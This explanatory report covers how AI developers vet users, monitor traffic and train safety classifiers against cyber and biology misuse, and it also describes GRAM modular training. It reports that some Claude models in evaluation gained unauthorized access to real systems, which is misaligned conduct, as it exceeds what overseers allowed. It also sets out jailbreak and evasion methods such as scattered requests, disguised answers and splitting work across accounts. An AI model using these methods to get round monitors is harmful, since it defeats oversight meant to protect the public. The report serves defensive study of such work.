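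In every tier, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference. Approval for cyber use doesn't unlock restricted biology capabilities.

A security firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a testing accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalog of software flaws. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and supply a client reference or an edited document from a recent job. A company's in-house team must describe itself, document the company's security program, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic asks for links it can check itself, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

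The security duties also increase with the tier. Defense members need multi-factor login and must replace their API keys every week until December 15, 2026, when Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys. Red Team members need background checks, devices that the organization controls, and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic can enforce some of these requirements in software, but it relies on the organization's assurance that the background checks take place.

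The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. An applicant must show that it has authority to test critical systems and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify an applicant, because Anthropic thinks Defense Access suits most grid operators. The published rules don't specify whether the government can veto an applicant or only advise.

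By December the two programs had become quite similar, although OpenAI started with individuals and Anthropic with large institutions. Both now restrict individuals to defensive work. Anthropic adjusts the safeguards on the same models for each tier, whereas OpenAI also trains separate cyber models. Anthropic specifies more clearly what counts as evidence, so a rejected firm has a better idea of what was missing. OpenAI lists no government review in its published criteria.

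### Services built on restricted access

Few hospitals or water companies will apply for either program, because they buy most of their security from specialists. The company running each program therefore has rules for specialists who use a restricted model on behalf of their customers.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from direct access, since a malicious user can try to steer the model toward harm. A user who receives only a patch or a security alert has far less opportunity to do so. For example, Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, runs Mythos 5 on a customer's code and returns only a list of flaws with suggested fixes.

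Security firms in the program can apply to offer a managed service, in which their own staff operate the model and review whatever the customer receives. They can also apply to build what Anthropic calls a constrained product, a defensive tool whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic was not accepting constrained products in October but has since opened applications for them at the Defense tier. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts. Each service needs its own approval, and a firm that serves customers without approval can lose its access.

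OpenAI forbids all customer-facing use of Daybreak access. It runs a separate partner program that lets approved companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco build its cyber abilities into their products, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

Restricting users to finished outputs works well for patches and alerts, but less well for lists of unfixed flaws, which an attacker could use. Someone still has to check that the customer has a right to the code. Anthropic limits managed services to systems the customer owns or operates, but ownership is harder to establish for open-source code because anyone can copy and submit it.

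### Managed access in biology

Anthropic has a counterpart for biology, the Life Sciences Verification Program. *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists cyber defenders and vetted life scientists as the people who can use the company's most restricted model.

Vetting may matter even more in biology than in cybersecurity. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue that filters that inspect requests or outputs are poorly suited to biology, because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new biological sequence will do. They propose three tiers of customer checks, modeled on banks' checks against money laundering.

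Many biological AI tools are specialized models that predict the properties of proteins or design new ones, and their makers often publish the weights. In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). The framework sorts the tools into four risk levels and sets different conditions for receiving the whole model and for using it through an API.

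| Risk level | Example | Who may receive the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of protein or genome sequences, not validated by experiment | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that escape existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
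| 4, high | Trained on genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments | Legitimate users whose specific project requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. A user who must also have a reason for using the capability goes through a stronger identity check, such as a video call, and shows some connection to the scientific community, such as publications. To verify a specific project, the developer might look at grant documents or call a colleague of the user. These checks follow the practice of companies that make DNA to order, though those companies require further checks for dangerous sequences, often including a biosafety officer's signature.

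The requirements for an API are one level lower because the host keeps the controls that a developer loses by handing over the weights. A license can forbid recipients of a full model from sharing it but can't physically stop them. Scientists have good reasons to want the weights, including checking published results and improving the model. For the riskier tools, Carter and Butchello suggest hosting the weights in a protected environment where approved scientists can work with them but can't export them. This seems much safer than relying on a license.

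Running such checks takes money and staff. A university laboratory where people leave every few years may struggle to maintain even a simple registration system. Carter and Butchello therefore want funders to offer cheap or free hosting to developers who manage access properly.

### The unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview

An intruder who doesn't come in through a customer avoids the customer checks. Forum members who got into Mythos Preview used it regularly from the day Anthropic announced Glasswing. They still had access when Bloomberg reported the intrusion on April 21, 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, so the unauthorized use had lasted at least two weeks.

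AFP's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that the group got in through the computer system Anthropic reserves for its vendors, not through one of the approved companies. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment. The wording suggests, but doesn't prove, that the company learned of the problem from outside.

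Anthropic told CBS News, in *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, that it uses a small number of vendors to help develop its models. It had so far detected no breach beyond the vendor environment and no compromise of its own systems. This suggested that the company's other secrets were safe, but the group could already use the model that Anthropic was trying to restrict. David Lindner, the security executive who had called a leak inevitable, inferred that China must have gained access too. That was a guess, though a better-funded intruder would have had little reason to tell a reporter about its access.

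Anthropic had chosen its partners carefully, but they were not the only ones who could reach the model. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* presented the case as a warning about relying on vendor environments instead of technical controls. A developer needs to hold its contractors to at least the standards it sets for customers, with named users, short-lived credentials and monitoring, and should give contractors only the models they need for their work. Anthropic's October rules impose several of these controls on customers but would not by themselves have stopped someone who came in through a vendor.

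A vendor's environment was the weak point again that summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for evaluation, gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. No intruder was involved this time. The models reached the internet because a third party's test environment was set up incorrectly.

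### Exclusion and privacy

Independent researchers who develop exploits can't apply for Anthropic's or OpenAI's offensive tier, although OpenAI has made some exceptions. Starting a one-person company may not help, because Anthropic requires a company to have two certified testers or another credential, such as a recent CVE credit.

Access can also depend on location. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak everywhere. Anthropic says in an October edition of its *Cyber Verification Program* that it considers the laws where an organization operates and the risk that someone could compel the organization to hand over its access. Location limits can exclude a hospital that may face the same attackers as one in Chicago.

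Defenders can benefit from a restricted model without direct access when someone else uses it to repair software they share. When Mozilla used Mythos to repair Firefox, everyone who installed the update was safer, wherever they lived. But such repairs don't protect a program that only one small country's tax office uses. Security products built on restricted models could help there, if their makers sell them in that country.

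Carter and Butchello's interviewees worried that measures of legitimacy favor established, wealthy institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Some wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person rather than an automated check to judge unusual cases. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, is planning managed access for its biological AI system and wants clear, objective criteria fixed in advance. Applicants can contest a fixed rule more easily, but a human reviewer can admit a good scientist whose university has no website. A sensible program would publish its rules and let a reviewer make exceptions in the applicant's favor.

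Vetting also reduces applicants' privacy. They may have to give an AI company their identity documents and a photo of their face, and researchers who work under pseudonyms may refuse. Members' requests can also contain details of unfixed flaws, which gives attackers a reason to steal the records a company keeps for monitoring.

The companies can reply that most people never need vetting, which is reasonable as long as the ordinary safeguards are accurate. Anthropic's ordinary models will review code and patch known flaws for anyone, and the company plans to let eligible organizations keep the retained data in cloud storage they control. But when Anthropic launched its public model Fable 5 in June, it admitted that deliberately cautious settings would divert some legitimate security work to a weaker model. Honest users whose work is diverted then have a reason to submit a passport for vetting.

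OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected Blue accounts. It apologized, but those users had to reapply with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. Neither company describes a way to appeal to anyone outside the company.

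### Companies that decide who counts as a defender

In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described organizations lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security vendor with a stronger model can find flaws that its rivals miss, so restricting access for safety also affects which vendors win customers. A company that approves some applicants and rejects others therefore favors some vendors, whether it wants to or not, although Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, had told reporters in April that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". Selective access also let Anthropic and OpenAI sell their most powerful models while they were considering going public.

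The companies' best defense for deciding who gets access is that somebody has to, since giving everyone the same access would either block honest users or expose the public to misuse. Published criteria make favoritism easier to spot, especially when they are as specific as Anthropic's for Red Team Access. Requiring a firm to have two certified testers is crude, but a rejected firm can at least tell whether the company applied the same rule to a competitor.

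Shevlane's answer, that governments could set the terms, applies here too, and Anthropic has partly adopted it for its top tier. But an elected government is accountable to its own citizens, not to people abroad. If a Brazilian power company wanted to use Specialized Access to test its grid, US officials would take part in the decision. Anthropic also says it is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might repurpose the capability. Many people would agree with that policy, but it still leaves a private company to judge which public bodies to trust.

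### Approved users who turn or get hacked

A review can establish what someone has done so far, but an employee with an excellent record can later take a bribe or develop a grudge. An outsider can also take over an honest employee's account. In either case, the requests may look like the work the developer approved.

The security duties address stolen accounts most directly. A hardware key stops most attackers who have stolen a password, and an API key that expires within a week gives a thief less time to use it than a permanent one. Dishonest insiders are harder to stop. Background checks may screen out a few, and a cap on users limits how many people a developer has to trust.

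Even a strict cap on users per organization can leave many people with access. If 200 organizations each filled all 25 places in Anthropic's top tier, the total would be 5,000 people. Suppose, for illustration, that each person had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance per year of misusing that access or losing control of their account. The chance of at least one case in a year would be 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. Developers should therefore plan for an approved account to be misused or compromised eventually.

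How much harm follows then depends on monitoring. If a penetration tester starts probing a bank that isn't a client, the developer may be able to notice and close the account. An attack on a former client is harder to notice, because the target looks familiar and the permission may have expired only last week. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that each test is authorized, but a dishonest tester can lie. Withdrawing access stops further use of the model, but the user keeps any exploit the model has already produced.

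## Blocking requests and answers during use

Vetting covers only some of a served model's users, so companies also run automated checks while the model is working. These checks can stop an answer before the user receives all of it.

### One request, from arrival to outcome

If someone asks Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's public models, for code that exploits a flaw in a company's login page, the model may decline because Anthropic trained it to refuse such requests. Refusal training works fairly well against plain requests but poorly against jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested thousands of jailbreaks about chemical weapons on an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that the model's training alone stopped only 14% of them.

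A safety classifier also checks the request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company's classifiers read everything the model reads, including uploaded files and web search results. Otherwise an attacker could put the real request in an attachment. But this means an innocent user can trigger a block with text that someone else wrote.

If the model starts to answer, a classifier checks the answer as it appears. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the classifier can update its score after each one. When the score passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. The cutoff must also work correctly. In an early test of Anthropic's system, one tester seemed to have beaten the classifiers completely, but the researchers then found a fault that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifiers raised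 a flag.

Running a strong classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so a company can first screen traffic with a detector that needs less and send only suspicious exchanges to the classifier. SC Media reported that the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 work this way. The detector checks the model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and a classifier then makes the final decision.

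In this example, the system would probably rerun the request on Opus 4.8, a weaker model with its own safeguards, instead of Opus 5.5. Anthropic calls this a fallback, and the user sees a notice that the model has changed. Anthropic blocks some requests outright without a fallback, such as attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, which would be useful for distillation.

When a classifier blocks an API request, the program that sent it gets a refusal unless its developer has set up a fallback. According to Anthropic, the refusal includes a label for the classifier that fired. The label can help an honest developer work out what went wrong, but it can also help an attacker decide what to reword. Anthropic makes this probing more expensive by charging for some requests it blocks before any answer appears, including those its biology classifiers stop.

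The company can also count a flag against the account. Anthropic says it considers "account trust signals" when it adjusts its safeguards, but it doesn't list those signals. None of these measures removes an ability from the model.

### Turning written rules into training data

A classifier learns from examples, but real requests for help with chemical weapons are rare, so Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had language models write the examples. They started from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary English for what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the harmful categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. The researchers found the harmless list essential for limiting wrongful refusals, presumably because a classifier trained without it learns to flag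 chemistry in general.

The researchers gave the rules to a model that had no refusal training. It wrote requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals. The researchers then multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent new attacks, and they added ordinary harmless text from contractors. Finally, they fine-tuned two language models on the combined data, one to judge requests and one to judge answers.

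Classifying answers is harder than classifying requests, because the classifier must judge an answer before it is complete. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. During training, the researchers penalized it at every token for the gap between that estimate and the correct label for the whole answer. If two answers begin with the same harmless sentences and only one turns harmful, this penalty pushes the estimate for the shared opening toward 50%, even though nothing in the opening is dangerous.

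A company that builds classifiers from written rules can change what they block by rewriting the rules and retraining. Anthropic did this for Fable 5, which launched in June with almost all biology questions blocked (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). A user who wanted help reading a lab result was likely to get a weaker model. Over several weeks, Anthropic added detailed descriptions of harmless uses to the rules, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it gave no figure for those the classifier misses.

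### What the 2025 classifiers achieved

Sharma and colleagues were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work on nearly every question in a subject. A novice trying to make a weapon would need many reliable answers and could not tell a wrong one from a right one. The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a technique that extracted answers to ten forbidden questions. None of the 113 reports they received described a technique that extracted all ten answers with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

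By a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, the best tester got six answers out of ten. If a weapon takes ten steps and an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting good instructions for each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation to argue that classifiers can provide strong protection even if they block only some answers. They call it only illustrative, and it probably overstates the protection, because a determined person can look up a missing step elsewhere or try again.

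The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in a commercial product. The researchers then built a more practical version with smaller models, many more harmless categories and new thresholds. On automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, with a larger increase for chemistry questions, and required 23.7% more computation.

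The two sets of results come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, which refused far too much, while the practical version faced mainly prepared attacks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says participants in a public challenge to break the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

### The 2026 successor

The 2025 system judged requests and answers separately, and attackers learned to exploit that separation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack. In one, the attacker scatters a harmful request through a long harmless text and has the model reassemble it. In the other, the attacker gets the model to answer in disguised language that looks innocent to anyone who hasn't seen the request.

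These tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%. Its score fell to 32.3% under one attack, but only to 49% under another. The difference worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's performance even less.

The researchers first replaced the pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which processes the request and answer together. This increased the compute used for classification by half, so they added a lighter classifier in front of it. The lighter classifier still accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it had to process everything.

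They therefore switched to a linear probe for the first stage. When a model processes text, it computes a long list of internal numbers, called activations, for each token. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a harmfulness score. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. On the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

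Two changes made the probe reliable. The researchers averaged its score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer. During training, they also weighted each token's error in proportion to e raised to the power of its averaged score, so tokens with low scores hardly count. This solved the problem of harmless openings, because the probe can give them low scores with little penalty even if the answer later becomes harmful. Training still heavily penalizes high scores in harmless answers.

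In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a classifier. The system then decides whether to block them using a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. The table compares the four designs. A "high-risk flaw" is an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk flaws found | Real traffic refused |
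|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The most convincing result is the drop in added compute. The final design adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, down from 23.7% for the 2025 system, which is low enough to run it on all traffic. Anthropic tested it on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a "shadow" deployment, which recorded what the system would have blocked without blocking anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the next stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05%.

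Anthropic describes that 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But the original design refused only 0.073% when the researchers rebuilt it for this comparison, so much of the improvement may have come from better tuning rather than the new design.

The evidence on security is encouraging but limited. If testers had found high-risk flaws at the same rate as in the first design, they would have found about 3.7 in 198,000 attempts. Even at that rate, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time if flaws turn up at random. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system. No paid tester found one for the version with the low-compute classifier either, but experts outside the program did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

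### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a company receives 10 million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful. Its detector catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. Each day it flags 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones (0.0005 × 9,999,900), so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real.

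Now suppose the company adds a second check whose mistakes are independent of the first's. It confirms 95% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, leaving about 90 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones flagged. More than a quarter of the alarms are now real, but the company misses about 10 harmful requests a day instead of 5.

The company's response should depend on what share of the alarms are real. If it banned every account the first detector flagged, it would ban about 50 innocent users for each guilty one. Sending the 5,000 flagged requests to a weaker model would do much less damage. After the second check, only about 340 alarms remain, few enough for a small team to read before deciding whether to close an account.

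In practice, the two checks won't be fully independent. A virologist's question about a dangerous virus is likely to trigger almost any detector. If the second check passed half of the false alarms to the team instead of 5%, the team would have 2,500 to read. A company therefore benefits from combining detectors that work differently. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less on jailbreak attempts than two separate classifiers did, which helps explain why the combination worked so well.

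Their probe can also be wrong far more often than the detector in this example, because it only flags requests for a second check. At 5.5%, it would send 550,000 of the 10 million requests to that check, but most of those users would never notice it.

### Prohibited work and dual-use work

The arithmetic above depends on everyone agreeing about which requests are harmful, and in cybersecurity people often disagree. In July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories that its classifiers for Fable 5 are meant to distinguish.

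| Category | Examples | Public access on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing malware | Blocked |
| High-risk dual-use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Blocked |
| Low-risk dual-use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Often allowed, but Anthropic blocks a large share as a precaution |
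| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, analyzing malware | Allowed, apart from false alarms |

Anthropic blocks both prohibited and high-risk dual-use requests from ordinary users, but it treats the two categories differently for vetted users. It said it would block high-risk dual-use work until it had better ways to limit access to known good actors, and its verification tiers now open much of that work to approved professionals. A prohibited request, such as one for ransomware, would be unacceptable even from a verified user, because ransomware helps criminals a great deal and defenders very little.

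Where to draw the line between the two categories is a matter of judgment. In July, Anthropic's prohibited list included techniques for evading security software, although the company acknowledged that defenders regularly use them. Since October, its Red Team tier has covered imitating real attackers and building offensive tools, which would be hard to do realistically without some of those techniques. Anthropic's current list of activities forbidden in every tier is shorter and doesn't mention evasion.

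The line between high-risk and low-risk work also depends on what other models can find. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that found it just before then would have given attackers something new, whereas today every scanner detects it. This rule is sensible for any single flaw, but it has the same weakness as judging releases by marginal risk, because Anthropic's classifiers can permit more as competitors' models improve.

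Anthropic also blocks many requests that it considers probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests the "safety margin". The company sets its classifier to allow only requests that look very clearly safe, so that a jailbreak that slightly shifts the classifier's judgment gives access only to fairly harmless work. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

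The safety margin was first seriously tested within days of the launch, when Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an exploit. After the US government learned of their report, it imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model in June. Anthropic then found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and concluded that the researchers had reached only the safety margin. If so, the margin worked as intended, but nobody outside the company could easily have known that at the time.

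Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### Harm that no single request reveals

Checking each exchange separately can't detect a harmful project if every part of it looks innocent. Someone planning to break into a network might ask one day for a program that lists its machines, and on another day for one that copies files between them. System administrators need both kinds of program. A better classifier wouldn't help much, since neither request is harmful by itself.

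An attacker can also spread the work over several accounts. The hacktivist who rotated stolen API keys in effect did this, because each customer's records contained only part of the campaign. Using several companies' models hides even more. Someone could use a strong served model for the difficult but innocent-looking parts and a downloaded model with no safeguards for the rest. No one but the attacker would then see the whole project.

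Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes an attack in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a request in the hope that one will get through. A system that judges each variation separately and keeps no record of it gives the attacker a fresh chance every time. The attack is easier to spot if the company looks at the account as a whole, because the repeated failures are then visible.

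Counting the flags on each account can by itself help a company tell misuse from false alarms. If a user sends 1,000 harmless requests in a month, each with an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm, the expected number of flags is 0.5, and the chance of five or more is only about 1 in 6,000. Five flags on one account are therefore much stronger evidence of misuse than one flag on each of five accounts. But false alarms aren't independent, since a virologist's legitimate work may set off the classifier every working day. The company needs to know something about the user before it acts on the count, which is another use for the information it collects through vetting.

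Monitoring can also detect a stolen key. If someone suddenly starts using an accounting firm's key at three in the morning to send requests about breaking into networks, the change is suspicious even if a security firm could have sent the same requests legitimately.

### Customers who want no records

A company can compare today's requests with last week's only if it kept some record of last week's. Many business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the company doesn't store their requests or the model's answers. A law firm may owe its clients this confidentiality, and banks and hospitals must follow rules about who can see their data.

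A company can still count flags without storing any requests. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with zero data retention. Counting flags helps detect repeated attempts but not a project split into innocent-looking parts, because those parts may never trigger a flag. To find such a project, a monitoring system has to compare the requests themselves.

When Anthropic released its Mythos-class models to customers on June 9, 2026, it required all customers to let it keep their conversations for 30 days. The rule covers Fable 5 and its successors, which share their underlying models with the Mythos line. Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations by default. When an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. OpenAI also keeps API records for up to 30 days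 by default, but lets approved customers opt out.

Many regulated businesses struggled to use models under Anthropic's rule, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since looked for a way to monitor data they can't read. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer keeps the records on its own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's with encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems search related requests for patterns. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem, and can then restrict the account.

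Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system. The customer can store the records in its own cloud account, Anthropic's software analyzes them, and any flags go to the customer's staff. Anthropic says more than 100 customers helped develop it.

Both systems work well when a customer's key has been stolen or one of its employees is dishonest, because the customer wants to find the culprit and can read the records. They work much less well when the customer itself is dishonest. A company set up as a front for attackers would receive the warnings about its own attacks. OpenAI would at least get a signal, but it wouldn't see the content that triggered it. Since most alarms are false, OpenAI would have to choose between restricting a customer that is probably innocent and waiting for more signals. An honest customer can clear itself by showing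 OpenAI the records, so a refusal to share them may suggest misuse, though a law firm might have good reasons to refuse.

OpenAI also reserves the right to retain particular customers' flagged content and have people review it when needed to investigate or prevent severe risks. It promises to notify those customers in writing beforehand. This notice protects honest customers from secret surveillance, but it also gives dishonest ones time to stop or move elsewhere.

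For now, some of the most capable access comes with the least monitoring. Anthropic is letting eligible customers use Fable models with zero retention until its new system is ready, and its latest program rules still describe general availability as upcoming. Organizations with this exemption can also use the Cyber Verification Program without retention for their internal work. The classifiers then block less because Anthropic has approved the user, and Anthropic keeps no requests that it could search for patterns. Anthropic knows who these customers are, which probably makes the exemption reasonable for a large bank, but a thief who took over the bank's account would also benefit from it.

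In October, Anthropic said that Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service through which many businesses use Claude, could not yet support human review of safety flags. The program normally requires this review, so Anthropic opened it on Bedrock only to customers who were already exempt from data retention. Other Bedrock customers had to wait or use Claude another way, even if they were willing to let Anthropic keep their data.

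Where Anthropic keeps records, it normally deletes them after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them. That is long enough to cover a burst of jailbreak attempts, but an attacker could spread an innocent-looking project over six months. Anthropic would then have deleted most of the earlier requests by the time the last one arrived.

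## Building several capability levels into one model

A user whose jailbreak gets past a safety classifier reaches a model that still has the dangerous ability. A provider could avoid this by extending Google DeepMind's idea of two versions and running a different model for each group of users. Someone who got past every filter on the public model would then reach a model that had learned little about, say, virology.

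The direct way to make such models is to leave texts on a restricted subject out of the training data, which is called data filtering. Each filtered model has one fixed set of abilities, or capability profile, so a provider that wants five profiles has to train five models. If one training run cost $100 million, five would cost $500 million. OpenAI's separate cyber model doesn't solve this problem, because it differs from the public model mainly in which requests it refuses rather than in what it can do.

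Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes research that aims to get the equivalent of several filtered models by training only one. The company has not used the method in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

### A core network with removable modules

The method is called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. The company AE Studio developed it with Anthropic, and Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues published it in July 2026 in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*.

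Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer contains a large bank of artificial neurons, and much of a model's factual knowledge seems to be stored in these banks. In each layer, GRAM keeps the large bank as a core and adds a much smaller bank, called a module, for each restricted subject.

During training, software repeatedly shows the model a batch of text and calculates how to change each weight so that the model predicts the text better. These changes are called the gradient. In ordinary training, every batch can change every weight, so knowledge of virology spreads through the whole network. GRAM routes the gradient by using each batch's label to determine which weights may change.

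| Training text | Parts that make the prediction | Parts that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| General | The core, joined by one random module 20% of the time | Every part that made the prediction |
| Virology | The core and the virology module | The module every time, the core half of the time |
| Unlabeled (in a separate experiment) | The core and all modules | All of them |

These percentages come from the main experiment. Anthropic's summary describes a simpler version, in which the core never learns from virology text and so misses any general skill that text could teach. In a small test on children's stories, Roland and colleagues found that the model improved on every subject, including the ones they were trying to remove, when the core learned from restricted text more often. Developers therefore have to give up some overall performance to get a cleaner separation.

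The random module in the first row also keeps the core from doing worse when a module is on, as it would if it had only been trained without one. But if a random module is always on during training, the core comes to depend on having one and does badly when the provider switches them all off.

After training, the provider chooses which modules run for each user. A layer's output is the core's output plus the outputs of the modules that are on. The provider can also delete a module that is off.

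### Measuring what a model has lost

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, so a lower loss is better. Losses are hard to compare across subjects because some kinds of text are easier to predict than others. They are also hard to compare across models because a small improvement late in training can take a huge amount of computation.

Roland and colleagues therefore convert each loss into an amount of training, which they call the compute ratio. They first train an ordinary model, the baseline, on all the data and record its loss on each subject as it learns. For any other model, they then calculate:

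compute ratio = (training the baseline needed to reach this model's loss) ÷ (training the baseline needed to reach its own final loss)

Suppose the baseline trains for 100,000 steps. If a GRAM model with its virology module off predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did at step 60,000, its compute ratio for virology is 0.6. A subject that the provider leaves on should score about 1. The ideal score for a removed subject is 0, but no usable model gets close, because a model that has never seen a virology paper can still predict much of the English in one.

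A model with a compute ratio of 0.6 may have a loss only slightly higher than the baseline's, so the ratio is not the share of knowledge left. Roland and colleagues fit the baseline's progress with a curve in which loss falls as a power of the number of steps. If that power were −0.1, a ratio of 0.6 would correspond to a loss about 5% higher than the baseline's (0.6⁻⁰·¹ ≈ 1.05). A gap that small can still matter if it is concentrated on specialist terms. In sample sentences from virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, switching off a module raised the loss mainly on terms such as "latency" and "fission", and hardly at all on ordinary grammar.

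Roland and colleagues trained a tiny model on two million children's stories about 48 topics and gave four of the topics their own modules. In one prompt, a boy named Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. The model had him meet a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and find tiny robots working in the fields when it was off. On average, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics whose modules were on and 0.77 on topics whose modules were off, almost the same as separately filtered models (0.96 and 0.78).

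### The 800-million-parameter experiment

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The training data also included about 40 million tokens on each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that represented specialized code. The cybersecurity texts were academic papers, so the experiment is weak evidence about practical skills such as writing exploits.

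The researchers compared GRAM with three main alternatives on five profiles. One profile had only general knowledge, and each of the others added a single restricted subject. They also attacked each model by fine-tuning it on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, to test whether the removed knowledge was really gone.

| Method | How it produces the profiles | Computing to train all five (ordinary model = 1) | Removal after the attack |
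|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Trains a separate model for each | 5 | Largely held |
| GRAM | Trains one model with a module for each subject | 1 | About as good as filtering |
| Adapters (LoRA) | Trains one model on general text, then a small add-on for each subject | 1 | About as good as filtering |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | Trains one model on everything, then retrains copies to be unsure about the removed subjects | 1 | Mostly reversed |

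Before the attack, GRAM and the adapters also performed almost the same as filtering on general text, on the subjects they kept and on the subjects they removed. Each GRAM module has 49 million parameters, so storing all four adds about a quarter to the model's weights. Running the model with one module takes only about 6% more computing than running it with none.

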